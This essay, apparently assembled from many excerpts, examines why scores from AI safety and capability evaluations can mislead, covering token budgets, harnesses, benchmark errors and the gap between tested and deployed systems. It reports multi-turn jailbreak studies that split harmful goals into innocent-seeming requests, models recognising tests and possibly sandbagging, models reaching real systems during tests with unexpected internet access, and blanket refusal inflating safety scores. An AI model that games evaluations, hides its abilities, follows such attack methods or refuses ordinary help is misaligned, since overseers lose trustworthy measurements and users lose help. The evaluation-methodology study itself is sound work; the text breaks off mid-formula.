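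Most of the gain from repeated submission often came early. Three submissions were enough for 90% of it on FrontierMath and HealthBench, while Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13. On that test, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the model was told that an answer was wrong and 9.3 points when it wasn't. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the test's multiple-choice questions because a model that is told when its guesses are wrong will eventually pick the right letter.

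Whether a tester should give feedback depends on whether the model's user would get it. Somebody attacking a server finds out at once whether an exploit worked, so the higher figure is more realistic for hacking. A novice following a laboratory protocol may not learn for weeks that a step failed, and may never learn which one.

The scoring rule in these experiments also favours the model. It counts a run as a success if any answer in it was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Scoring only the first or the last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The rule is still reasonable for assessing misuse whenever the user can recognise a successful answer.

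McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, using the same total number of tokens and counting a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it. Splitting the budget raised the average from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions need little more than thought. Two testers with the same model and token budget could therefore report scores 19 points apart on that test. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, splitting added only 2.8 points. Short runs help only if each is long enough to make progress, and on FrontierMath ten runs did not overtake one until the total budget reached 9 or 10 million tokens.

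### The success curve and its slope

A developer who runs a test at one budget learns one point on a curve. Long runs can supply the whole curve at no extra cost, provided the tester records when each success happened. For run *i*, let *s*ᵢ be its final score, which is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, and let *κ*ᵢ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. Then

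*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise

*y*(*t*) = the average of *S*ᵢ(*t*) over all runs

The cumulative success curve *y*(*t*) is the share of runs that succeeded within *t* tokens. If the model isn't told its budget, scoring only the first *t* tokens of a longer run should give about the same result as running it with a limit of *t* tokens. Kassianik and colleagues used this method to compare costs on Cybench.

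McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, which they call the cap:

*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The growth rate *g* is the score gain from the last doubling of tokens, divided by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.301) to convert it into points per tenfold increase. Growth counts as weak here if *g* is below 1 point. By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks.

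Take the 100-task cyber test again, where a score of 60 under the strongest conditions corresponds to the capability threshold. Suppose the developer allows 10 million tokens per task and the model solves 48 tasks, 42 of them within the first 5 million tokens. Then

*g* = (48 − 42) / 0.301 ≈ 20 points per tenfold increase

Each doubling of the token budget adds about six solved tasks. If that rate holds, the model will reach the threshold of 60 tasks with 40 million tokens, which is two doublings above the budget at which it fell 12 tasks short. With 100 million tokens, it will solve about 68.

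This estimate is much less certain than the score of 48. It depends on the six tasks that the model solved between 5 and 10 million tokens, and another hundred tasks of the same kind might have produced three or ten. The standard error of that count is about 2.4 tasks, and dividing by 0.301 gives a standard error of 8 points for the slope. The slope could plausibly be between 4 and 36, which puts the score at 100 million tokens between 52 and 84. A developer would need several hundred tasks to narrow this range much.

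A straight line relating score to the logarithm of spending must also fail eventually, because scores can't exceed 100%. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 76.1% of Cybench when Kassianik and colleagues counted only successes that cost up to $0.80, and 86.4% when they raised the limit to $2.10. At that rate, the score rises almost 25 points with each tenfold increase in spending, so it would reach 111% at $21.

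A flat curve is no safer to extrapolate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview both levelled off on The Last Ones, Sonnet probably because it could get no further and Mythos because it had already completed most of the steps. Other curves level off because of the test's rules. When models received no feedback, the rule against repeated answers ended at least 92% of the runs on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench. A scaffold that pushed a model to try something new at that point might have led to more successes. Limits on time or the number of steps can also flatten a curve.

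The curve can also steepen. If a task takes at least 20 million tokens, no run will solve it within 10 million, and the slope at 10 million won't show that a larger budget would help. So a slope near zero at the cap doesn't rule out further gains, though a steep slope is good evidence that the score understates what the model can do.

Many sources report a score without the budget used to obtain it, so readers cannot tell where the score lies on the curve of performance against budget. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks, including company documents and public leaderboards, and found that 69% did not state a token budget and 46% did not state how many answers a model could submit.

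### Why an old model's margin is too small for its successor

A developer could measure the shortfall once, by running a full-budget test on one model, and then reuse the result for later models. Suppose the current model solves 40 tasks on the low-budget version of the cyber test and 50 with a full budget. The shortfall is 10 tasks, so the developer sets the alert threshold for the low-budget version at 50 instead of 60. The next model solves 47 tasks on the low-budget version, which is too few to trigger the alert. But its shortfall is 18 tasks, so with a full budget it would have solved 65, which is above the original threshold of 60.

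The Institute's data suggest this is a real danger on some kinds of task. For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's curve rose after its first successes, then used Kendall's rank correlation to check whether newer models had steeper curves. The correlation is 1 if every newer model has a steeper curve than every older one and 0 if there is no pattern. It was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

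This is probably because extra tokens help only models that can use them to make progress. The two oldest models on FrontierMath levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept finding solutions. McFadyen and colleagues compared individual tasks and found that newer models solved more of them, especially hard ones, and solved them more consistently across runs. Newer models also needed fewer tokens per solved task on four of six benchmarks, so some of their progress shows up in scores even at small token budgets.

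Extra attempts, by contrast, helped newer models less. This held on all five benchmarks where the study tried splitting a budget into ten runs, and on FrontierMath three of the newest models did better with one long run. Newer models also tended to gain less from repeated submission on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, because they got more answers right the first time. A correction for too few tokens may therefore be too small for the next model, and a correction for too few attempts too large. These trends are rough, with six models on most benchmarks, and can't be used to set the size of either correction for an untested model, so the developer has to measure at least part of the curve again for each new generation.

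### Two harnesses, one model

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 can change greatly with the scaffold, even when the computing budget isn't what limits the model. In this benchmark, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and is scored on how efficiently it finishes them compared with people. In September 2026, the benchmark's maker tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds and reported 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other on the same day.

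ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model keeps only its own written notes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The table gives costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

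| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

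The two headline figures come from different effort levels. The gap is 35.9 points with maximum effort on both sides and 80.5 points with low effort. The better scores also cost less at every effort level, so a tester who spent more on the Standard harness to close the gap would have increased a cost that was already higher.

A tester with only the Standard harness would have had good reason to think Astra was near its limit, because its scores seemed to be levelling off somewhere in the sixties. Going from medium to high effort added 16.2 points, the next step added 4.5 and the last added 3.4. If a developer had set an alert threshold of 80% on this test, Astra would have scored below it with the Standard harness and well above it with the other.

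Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at the games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

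OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the same conclusion. The gap was also larger for Astra than for Sol, though the comparison is loose because the two sets of games differ. A 25-point correction based on Sol would have been too small for Astra at every effort level.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses makes progress look faster than it was. Press reports set Astra's 99.9%, from the other harness, beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and notes that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. With the Standard harness used for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large gain.

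ARC Prize now publishes both scores on the grounds that they serve different purposes. Using a common harness is the fairer way to compare companies. For a threshold on dangerous ability, the higher score is the relevant one because OpenAI already offers its customers the features that produced it.

### Memory limits, time limits and crashes

When a model works on a computer during a test, the computer's memory and processing power can also limit its score. Terminal-Bench 2.0 specifies how much of each a task should have. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model on this benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of those limits to no limits. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than under strict enforcement.

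Extra resources at first mainly prevented crashes, and later helped the model solve more tasks. Under strict limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure faults, often when the software shut down a task that briefly used too much memory. Allowing three times the specified resources cut this to 2.1%, but the score hardly moved because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while the crash rate fell by only 1.6 percentage points. The model was now succeeding with methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

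One task asks for a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models begin by installing a standard set of data-science tools, which uses up the memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and finish within the limit. A tight limit therefore lowers some models' scores more than others', because of a habit that would not hinder an attacker with a larger computer. The effect also depends on the test. On SWE-bench, a set of software repairs that need less memory, a fivefold increase in memory added only 1.54 points.

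The loss from a tight memory limit is a systematic error, although Anthropic calls all this noise. Scores also vary randomly. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at software repairs by three models in two scaffolds. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

The error from resource limits is fairly easy to remove. Terminal-Bench did so in version 4.0 by running its tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that did not affect the results. It also gave every task eight hours, and the most capable models now rarely run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out, and it used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole test, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

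### Whose effort to match

A tester can nearly always get a higher score by using more effort or computing power, so a developer needs a reason to stop at a given point. The usual reason is that the test should match the effort a particular person would make, but people disagree about who that person should be.

Some argue that tests should reflect ordinary use. Kassianik and colleagues favor comparing models at a fixed cost, because a company's security team has to pay for every step and cares little what a model could do with unlimited money. In their results, the choice of budget matters less for some work, such as investigating past attacks, where doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. OpenAI likewise recommends testing under the settings its own products use. Testing under ordinary conditions, like taking the mean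 over prompts, suits harms that arise in normal use, such as bad medical advice, but sets too low a standard for misuse.

The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to match what relevant adversaries would realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. Testing for a threshold about lone novices would then take less elicitation effort than testing for one about a well-funded group. McFadyen and colleagues similarly treat the low end of the success curve as evidence about attackers with few resources and the high end as evidence about those with many.

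That distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A novice doesn't need to know how to build a good scaffold if someone else has published one, and the Forum accepts that even people with modest resources can get past a model's refusals. Money is not much of a barrier either. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of Cybench at $1.16 per solved challenge. Longer attacks cost more, but McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of only about $80 for attempts at The Last Ones. A developer who tests what novices can do with a small budget and a plain prompt is assuming that novices won't look up published methods.

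Well-resourced attackers pose a different problem because they can concentrate their computing budget. A tester who runs 71 tasks five times each with 50 million tokens per run may use up to 17.75 billion tokens on one model. An attacker could use that many on a single target. Testing a whole benchmark at that depth is infeasible, so for this kind of attacker the developer has to extrapolate, with all the uncertainty of the worked example.

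Outside testers' scores will tend to reflect even less elicitation effort and computing than the developer's own. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), some testers say that companies now give them far less time with a model before its release, while the cost of computing soars. If an outside tester finds less ability than the developer did, the difference in effort is the first explanation to check, and the outside score should not count as reassurance until somebody has ruled that explanation out.

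The strictest standard is the best elicitation anyone will achieve while the model is in use. The Frontier Model Forum notes that techniques often improve rapidly just after a release, and suggests either allowing for this or treating a test result as valid for a limited time. A developer who assumed large future gains for every model could hardly release any. But some gains that look like future progress are already available. The two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score were in OpenAI's products when the low score appeared.

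How much future improvement a developer has to allow for depends mostly on whether it can still act later. A company that runs the model on its own computers can test again when a better scaffold appears and tighten its safeguards if the score has risen, so it needs to allow only for gains that might arrive before the next test. A company that publishes the weights gives up that option, so it would have to allow for the best effort anyone will ever make with the model, including further training, which is beyond the range of any success curve.

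## How do deployed systems differ from the systems that were tested?

Even if a developer finds the best prompt, scaffold and token budget for its 100-task cyber test, the system it tests may differ from the one customers use. Customers hold long conversations with the model, connect it to live tools and give it instructions the developer never saw. The public version may also have filters that the developer switched off for the test. Some of these differences raise a score and others lower it, often depending on whether the test measures ability or behaviour.

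Testing what a model can do is different from testing how it behaves when it gets the chance. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) reserves the term "safety evaluation" for tests of behaviour, which measure how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm and how severe that harm would be. Misuse requires both ability and compliance, because a model that could break into a network but always refuses is no help to an attacker.

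### Long conversations

Many safety tests send a model one harmful request and record whether it refuses. In a paper of recommendations based on its experience building tests, Anthropic argues that people usually get harmful help more gradually. A model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth", according to a passage Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Business Standard describes one of the paper's examples, in which a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they amount to planning a romance scam.

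Anthropic recommends that a second AI model play the user. It replies to each of the tested model's answers, so the conversation can develop differently each time the test runs. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives even one inappropriate answer.

Under that rule, longer conversations produce more failures even if the user never becomes more persuasive. If a model gives a bad answer with probability *q* on each turn, independently of the other turns, it fails a conversation of *k* turns with probability

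1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

A model with an independent 2% chance of failing on each turn will fail at least once in 9.6% of five-turn conversations and 18.3% of ten-turn conversations. Under a 5% limit, this model would pass a test that uses single prompts and fail one that uses five-turn conversations, so the number of turns should count as a test condition.

Cisco (2026), a networking company that also sells security products, compared single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It sent 2,006 single prompts to each model, 30,090 in total, and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks over 1,456 conversations. Cybersecurity Dive reported that attack success rates ranged from 2% to 65% with single prompts and from 8% to 88% in conversations.

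The change varied widely between models. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Gemini 3 Pro went from about 18% to 73%, GPT-5.4 rose roughly ninefold to nearly 25%, and Anthropic's Claude models went from the low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Under a hypothetical 10% limit, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models would have passed on single prompts but exceeded the limit in conversation.

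Extra attempts might explain much of the rise in success rates from single prompts to conversations. If each attempt independently succeeds 18% of the time, the chance of at least one success in six or seven attempts is about 73%, the same as Gemini's multi-turn rate. Attackers get those extra attempts in practice too, so this explanation matters little for a misuse threshold. But attacks on all three of Amazon's Nova models succeeded less often in conversations than with single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate, at 7.89%. Extra attempts can't lower a success rate, so Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn attacks probably differ in kind as well as in length.

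Similar results hold for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* describes STING, an automated test from the Swiss university EPFL. An attacking program splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent and adapts them during the conversation. Across 176 scenarios, this worked more often than single prompts, and about twice as often for some models. Success rates were similar in all seven languages the researchers tried, although they had expected translation into less common languages to weaken the agents' safety training, as earlier work had found with translated prompts.

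### What a refusal rate leaves out

Anthropic's paper also criticizes refusal rates as a measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, but it gives no support or directions to human help to people who need them. Its score makes it look safer than it is in use.

A test can also make a system look less safe than it is. A hospital's security team may ask how a type of attack works, and a good answer explains the defence while leaving out operational details. A test that fails every answer except a refusal would mark that answer as unsafe. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal together, and its *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* gives outside researchers the same advice.

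The rate of harmful answers and the rate of refusals to harmless questions need separate thresholds. If a developer averages them into one score, a model can give more harmful answers and keep the same score by refusing fewer harmless questions.

### Live tools and wrongly recorded tests

Live tools generally make a model more capable. With an internet connection, it can look up a published method, install software it lacks and check its own work. Live tools also raise the stakes in a test of behaviour, because the model can act on a bad decision instead of only writing about it.

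Most of Anthropic's cyber tests run without internet access, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Scores from these tests probably understate what a model could do for an attacker who is online. The gap may have widened since, because Anthropic has temporarily stopped many of the tests that do give models internet access, its November paper says. The company has also added live monitoring to web-search tests that can't run without a connection. These changes make testing safer but less like deployment, and Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh safety against realism.

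In 2026, developers also discovered that several evaluations they had believed were isolated had internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and disclosed three such incidents, all in tests built by an outside partner. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, among transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

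In all four, the test instructions said that there was no internet access, but the connection was live. Nobody had chosen to test this combination, and it matches neither the written record nor ordinary use. It could raise a model's score if the model found useful information online, or lower it if the model used up its token budget on unrelated work.

More runs would not reveal such a mistake, because every run would share it. The developer has to check the environment directly, for instance by attempting an outside connection before each run and storing the result with the score. Anthropic says checking all access paths beforehand would have helped it find the problem sooner.

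### Safeguards and system prompts

Developers usually test models for dangerous abilities with some safeguards off, which raises scores above what the public product would achieve. The size of the increase depends on which safeguards they remove. In the cyber tests that Anthropic reviewed, the models lacked the classifiers and monitoring used in public releases but kept their safety training. For other tests, the company uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training as well. A model can therefore have three different scores on the same test, depending on whether it has all of these safeguards, only its safety training, or none.

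Knowing a product's name may not be enough to tell which evaluation score applies. The commentator thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with looser safeguards on Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. When Fable's cybersecurity safeguards call for it, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos scores therefore show what Fable could do without its stricter safeguards, while Fable's own scores partly measure Opus 4.8.

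Developers should compare a model's score without safeguards with the capability threshold. To decide whether the product is safe enough to sell, they need a second test with the safeguards on and people trying to defeat them. Anthropic has some evidence of this kind from the first three incidents it disclosed. It found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and that a separate set of classifiers in its coding product would have blocked two. Three cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate.

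A system prompt, the standing instruction that a business gives a model before any user writes to it, can raise or lower the model's score. An instruction to discuss only cooking should make misuse rarer, while one that describes every user as an authorised security tester could make it more common. Developers can try some harmful system prompts before release, as Anthropic's automated audits do, but customers will write thousands of others.

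### Use inside the company before release

A developer's own staff often use a model before the public can, with more computing power, more access to internal systems and sometimes fewer safeguards. These conditions tend to let the model achieve more. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes an attempt to test models for this kind of use by simulating how they might behave when they assist with safety research inside AI companies.

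Internal use matters most for thresholds on AI that speeds up AI development. Thezvi reports that METR, an independent evaluation organisation, estimated that AI was accelerating research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. The relevant threshold was 2. Thezvi also cites an estimate of 1.88 with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so the data could not show that the company was below the threshold. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that it believed internal use of the model fell short of a factor of 2. The company later said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

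METR's speed-up estimate was for a newer internal model, but its hands-on tests used an early version of Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic released the final version to the public. The early version was stronger at AI research than the released one, so its score would overstate the released model's ability and understate what was available inside the company.

Outside testers are short of time and often work on early versions of a model. The UK institute had three working days with an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra, although several evaluators have adopted a standard stating that at least 20 are often necessary.

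### A different mix of users

When a model's users change, the meaning of a threshold can change too, even if the model, the test and the cut-off stay the same. The clearest example is a misuse classifier, a program that scores how suspicious each request is and flags those that score above a cut-off.

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. With *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *p* for the share of requests that are harmful, the share of flags that are correct is

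*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table applies this to a million requests.

| Harmful requests | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, almost all of the classifier's flags would be correct. In use, with one harmful request in 1,000, only one flag in 12 is correct. If the product then attracts many more ordinary customers and the harmful share drops to one in 10,000, reviewers find only one real case in every 106 flags.

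The number of flags falls only from 10,940 to 10,094, so a team that watches only the volume will miss the shift. To catch it, the team has to have people regularly check a sample of the flagged requests. To get back to 8.7%, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% without reducing the detection rate, and raising the cut-off alone is unlikely to do that.

A new mix of users can also change the classifier's error rates. For example, security professionals might join the service and ask legitimate questions that raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the share of flags that are correct would then fall from 8.7% to 3.1%.

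The same arithmetic applies to real detectors. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 write a short safety assessment of each conversation after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If the assessments also caught 78% of real harm, and one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, about 7% of flags would be correct. The true detection rate could be lower, because the 78% doesn't account for harm that both systems miss. Each assessment also includes a priority score, so reviewers can start with the most serious cases.

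### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition may appear in the model's answer or written reasoning, or only in its internal activity, which researchers can partly read with interpretability tools.

Test recognition undermines tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A model can pass a test of honesty it recognises by writing what an honest model would write, but it still has to solve the problems in a mathematics exam. The main risk for ability tests is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats this risk as a reason for caution. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher read the suspicious ones.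 They found no explicit sandbagging, though Anthropic conceded that this check could easily miss a subtle, unspoken form.

Models' awareness of being tested seems to be common and growing. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that this awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge rated how much awareness of the test had shaped what the model chose to do. The rating was high in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from different methods, so they don't form a single trend.

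Counting only the times a model mentions being tested can understate how often it recognizes a test. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5, which looked like an improvement, but further analysis by Anthropic and outside testers suggested that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

A model's awareness of being tested is easier to measure than the effect of that awareness on its behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts rose modestly, with limited effects on other tests, according to the passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This suggests that ordinary tests make the model look somewhat safer than it is. But Anthropic also raises the possibility that suspecting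 a test is part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the suspicion would also protect real users, and suppressing it would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports the opposite effect in models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model might ignore a warning in a test because it thinks the test is about something else, and OpenAI's experiments suggest that such beliefs help explain the gap. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models, though not for predicting how often they would misbehave.

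Without knowing the size and direction of awareness's effect on behaviour, a developer can't turn a rate of awareness into a margin. Suppose awareness shaped the model's choices in 43% of an audit's transcripts, and the audit found bad behaviour in 2% of all transcripts, all of it in the other 57%. If the model would have misbehaved at the same rate in the 43% had it not recognised the test, the true rate is 2/57, or 3.5%. If it would have misbehaved in all of the 43%, the true rate is 45%. Cheema complains that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. The complaint seems fair, especially as the suppression experiment on Opus 4.6 shows that researchers can attempt such an estimate.

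Researchers still disagree about how much models' awareness of being tested has already damaged evaluations. NPR quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam as warning that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models that believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it's very hard to ensure results are very informative beyond the settings tested. But he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

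### Testing the deployed configuration

A developer can test a product with fixed settings exactly as people will use it, but a general-purpose model has too many configurations to test them all. Ten system prompts, four scaffolds, three sets of tools, two levels of safeguards and three conversation lengths make 720 combinations, and 500 test items for each would take 360,000 runs. A developer could reasonably test the most heavily used configurations for behaviour and the most powerful ones for ability, but would have to leave most others untested.

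OpenAI tests models under conditions closer to real use by replaying past conversations. It removes identifying details and has different models continue each conversation from the same point. For agents, another model simulates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the software project and a record of what the tools originally returned. But inconsistencies in the simulated responses can reveal that the environment is artificial, and replays can include only the kinds of use that have already occurred.

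Monitoring the live product avoids the need for a simulation but has other problems. Users and tasks change from month to month, which makes models hard to compare, and when safeguards block a request, the developer can't see what the model would have done. Measuring rare failures also requires large samples. If a developer sees no failures in *n* independent conversations, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 conversations, the developer would need about 30,000 conversations with no failures. OpenAI therefore also uses AI auditors that search for bad behaviour by changing the task and trying again. These auditors can find rare failures but can't measure how often they happen in ordinary use.

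New configurations also keep appearing after release, and the developer can respond only by testing again. Anthropic describes building tests that represent a model's behaviour in deployment as an open research problem. Even a good solution may not last. OpenAI finds that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models can look artificial to the next.

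## How does the test itself change over time?

The developer of the 100-task cyber test tied its threshold to one set of tasks, one way of marking them and one method of turning the marks into a score. All of these change over the life of a test, which causes measurement drift. Testers fix mistakes, solutions leak onto the internet, models become able to solve even the hardest tasks, and statisticians find errors in the analysis.

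### Corrected tasks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version on 12 June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. The revision affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, and left 338 in the set.

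After the FrontierMath audit, scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A stable ranking is reassuring for people who use the test to compare models, but it's little help to anyone who has set a threshold score. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 20 of 100 problems, so correct answers to those earn nothing. A model that can solve half of those 20 and half of the other 80 scores 40 before the key is corrected and 50 after. A model that can solve 90% of each group goes from 72 to 90. The order is the same, but the first score rose by 10 points and the second by 18. No model could score above 80 on the faulty version, so an alert set at 85 could never have gone off.

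The share of faulty problems doesn't determine the size of the shift, because a model can sometimes guess the intended meaning of a badly worded problem. Measuring the shift requires running models on the corrected set, as Epoch did for a selection of notable models.

### Strict graders and leaked solutions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks. The model reads a bug report and the surrounding code and writes a fix, which passes if it satisfies tests the model can't see. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the slowdown came from the models or the test.

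OpenAI chose the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. The review found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the hidden tests required details that could not be worked out from the bug report. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description left out. If no honest solution could pass those 82 problems, the highest honest score on the whole set would be about 84%.

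GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the bug report didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. This is contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the test's problems or solutions. To see how common it was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks.

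Strict graders lower a score and contamination raises it, so both may have substantially affected a score of 80%. On a test of dangerous ability, strict grading is the worse problem because it can hide a model that has crossed the threshold, while a leaked solution causes a false alarm. OpenAI's questioning of the models shows that they had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores, so evaluators can't simply subtract the effect.

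The audit could find tests that were too strict but hardly any that were too lax, because OpenAI had chosen problems that o3 often failed.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate team of engineers found 249 (34.1%). The faults this time included lax tests that let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers identified this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and the automated review did so in 4.1%.

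If the engineers' count is right, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so at least 14 points of the 80.3% score came from broken tasks. With the lower count, at least 8 points did. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. A developer who had followed it and moved an alert threshold from one test to the other would have recalibrated the threshold to another faulty test.

### New tasks and new arithmetic for METR's time horizon

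METR, the independent evaluation organisation, reports a length of time instead of a percentage. It times skilled people on most of the tasks in its suite and estimates the rest, has a model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve to the results. The chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes people time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

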